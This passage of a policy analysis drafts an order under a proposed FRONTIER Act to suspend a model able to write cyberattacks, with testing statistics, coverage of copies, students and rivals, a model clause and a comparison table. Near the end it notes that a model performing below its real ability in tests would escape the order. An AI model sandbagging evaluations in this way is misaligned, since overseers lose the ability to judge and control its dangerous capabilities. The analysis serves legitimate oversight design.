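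An order should therefore specify what result is enough. Suppose a copy of A fails all of 59 independent attempts at writing a working attack. If its true success rate were 5%, the chance of that would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.05

The tester can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. Both figures assume that the tasks are realistic and that the model performs as well as it can.

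The FRONTIER Act lets only the developer named in an order request a hearing or ask the Secretary to lift the order. A hospital with a harmless copy would have to persuade A's developer to apply on its behalf. Whoever holds the model should have the right to rebut.

### Keeping harmless products on sale

A public list of covered models would help customers check whether their own systems use one. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a hospital might have no official text to consult for 45 days. The list could give product names, the labels that customers' software uses, and digital fingerprints of the weights. Hosting sites could compare uploaded files with the fingerprints automatically, though this would catch only exact copies.

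Quick rulings are a realistic demand, since Commerce's export regulations already set a 14-day limit for classifying a product, and the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary the same time to answer an application to lift an order. Fourteen days is still a long wait for a small firm, and a question such as whether an app's connection to A counts should be answerable within the three days suggested earlier.

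The FRONTIER Act would also allow an order to list narrow exceptions, such as one for a named hospital using A's hosted service for clinical work.

An expiry date makes officials re-examine the evidence and limits how many models an order can add. Two teams that each need three weeks per model can test only four in 45 days, so officials have to choose those four carefully. Without a rule on new findings like the FRONTIER Act's, officials would be tempted to renew an order just because the testing was unfinished.

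### A model clause

The following clause combines a name, descent and a capability test. An annex would list the identifiers, the test conditions, the score and the exceptions.

1. This order suspends the release, hosting and internal use of Model A, under any name.
2. It also covers every model made by altering A's weights or combining them with others. Anyone who holds such a model may have it released by showing that it scores below the annexed level.
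3. It covers any other model once the Secretary has tested it, found that it reaches the annexed level, and notified whoever holds it. Training on A's outputs is a reason to test a model early, but not a reason to suspend it untested.
4. Software that only sends requests to a covered model is outside this order. The model's operator must stop answering those requests unless the annex lists an exception.
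5. The Secretary will answer written questions about coverage within three working days and publish the answers. No penalty applies while an honest question is pending, except for models that contain A's weights.
6. This order lapses after 45 days.

The Secretary could issue most of this order under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, but point 3 would not cover the rival model or a small student model. Both took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they are outside the bill's outer class. To cover them, Congress would have to let the Secretary add smaller models after testing them.

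The table compares the clause with each definition used alone. It assumes a compute threshold of 10^26, capability tests run with safeguards off, a ban on actual use for autonomous attacks, and an order that A's developer stop offering models.

| Test case | Should the order cover it? | Name | Compute | Capability | Descent | Use | Developer | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attackers only | Yes | Yes |
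| Renamed twin | Yes, perhaps unless its safeguards are proven | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attackers only | Yes | Yes, unless excepted |
| Hospital model | Disputable | Doubtful | Yes | If able | Yes | No | If A's developer hosts it | Until a test clears it |
| Student model | If able | No | No | If found and able | All or none | Attackers only | No | If found and able |
| Rival model | Yes, on evidence | No | No | Once tested | No | Attackers only | No | Once tested |
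| Video generator | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | If A's developer made it | No |
| Transcription app | Perhaps its connection | Connection | Connection | Connection | Connection, or the whole app | No | Connection | Connection, unless excepted |

"All or none" means that a definition by descent covers either every student of A or no student, depending on whether it includes distillation.

The clause still wrongly leaves the rival model on sale for at least three weeks, until testers finish testing it. A's customers could switch to it the same evening. If ten rivals were as capable as A, six would still be untested when the order lapsed. Officials could ask the rivals' developers to limit access in the meantime, as they asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6, but the developers could refuse.

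It also misses any dangerous student that nobody has found. A's customer records help identify only people who collected answers through their own accounts, so they don't help find a student trained on a published collection. The order will also miss a model that performs below its real ability in the test, whether that model is a student, a rival or an altered copy of A.

The hospital model has the opposite problem, because the clause suspends it until somebody proves that it can't write attacks, even if fine-tuning has already removed that ability. A hospital would struggle to run 59 hacking trials to prove this. A listed exception can keep the model running for clinical work during the test, but only if officials learn about the hospital before the order takes effect.
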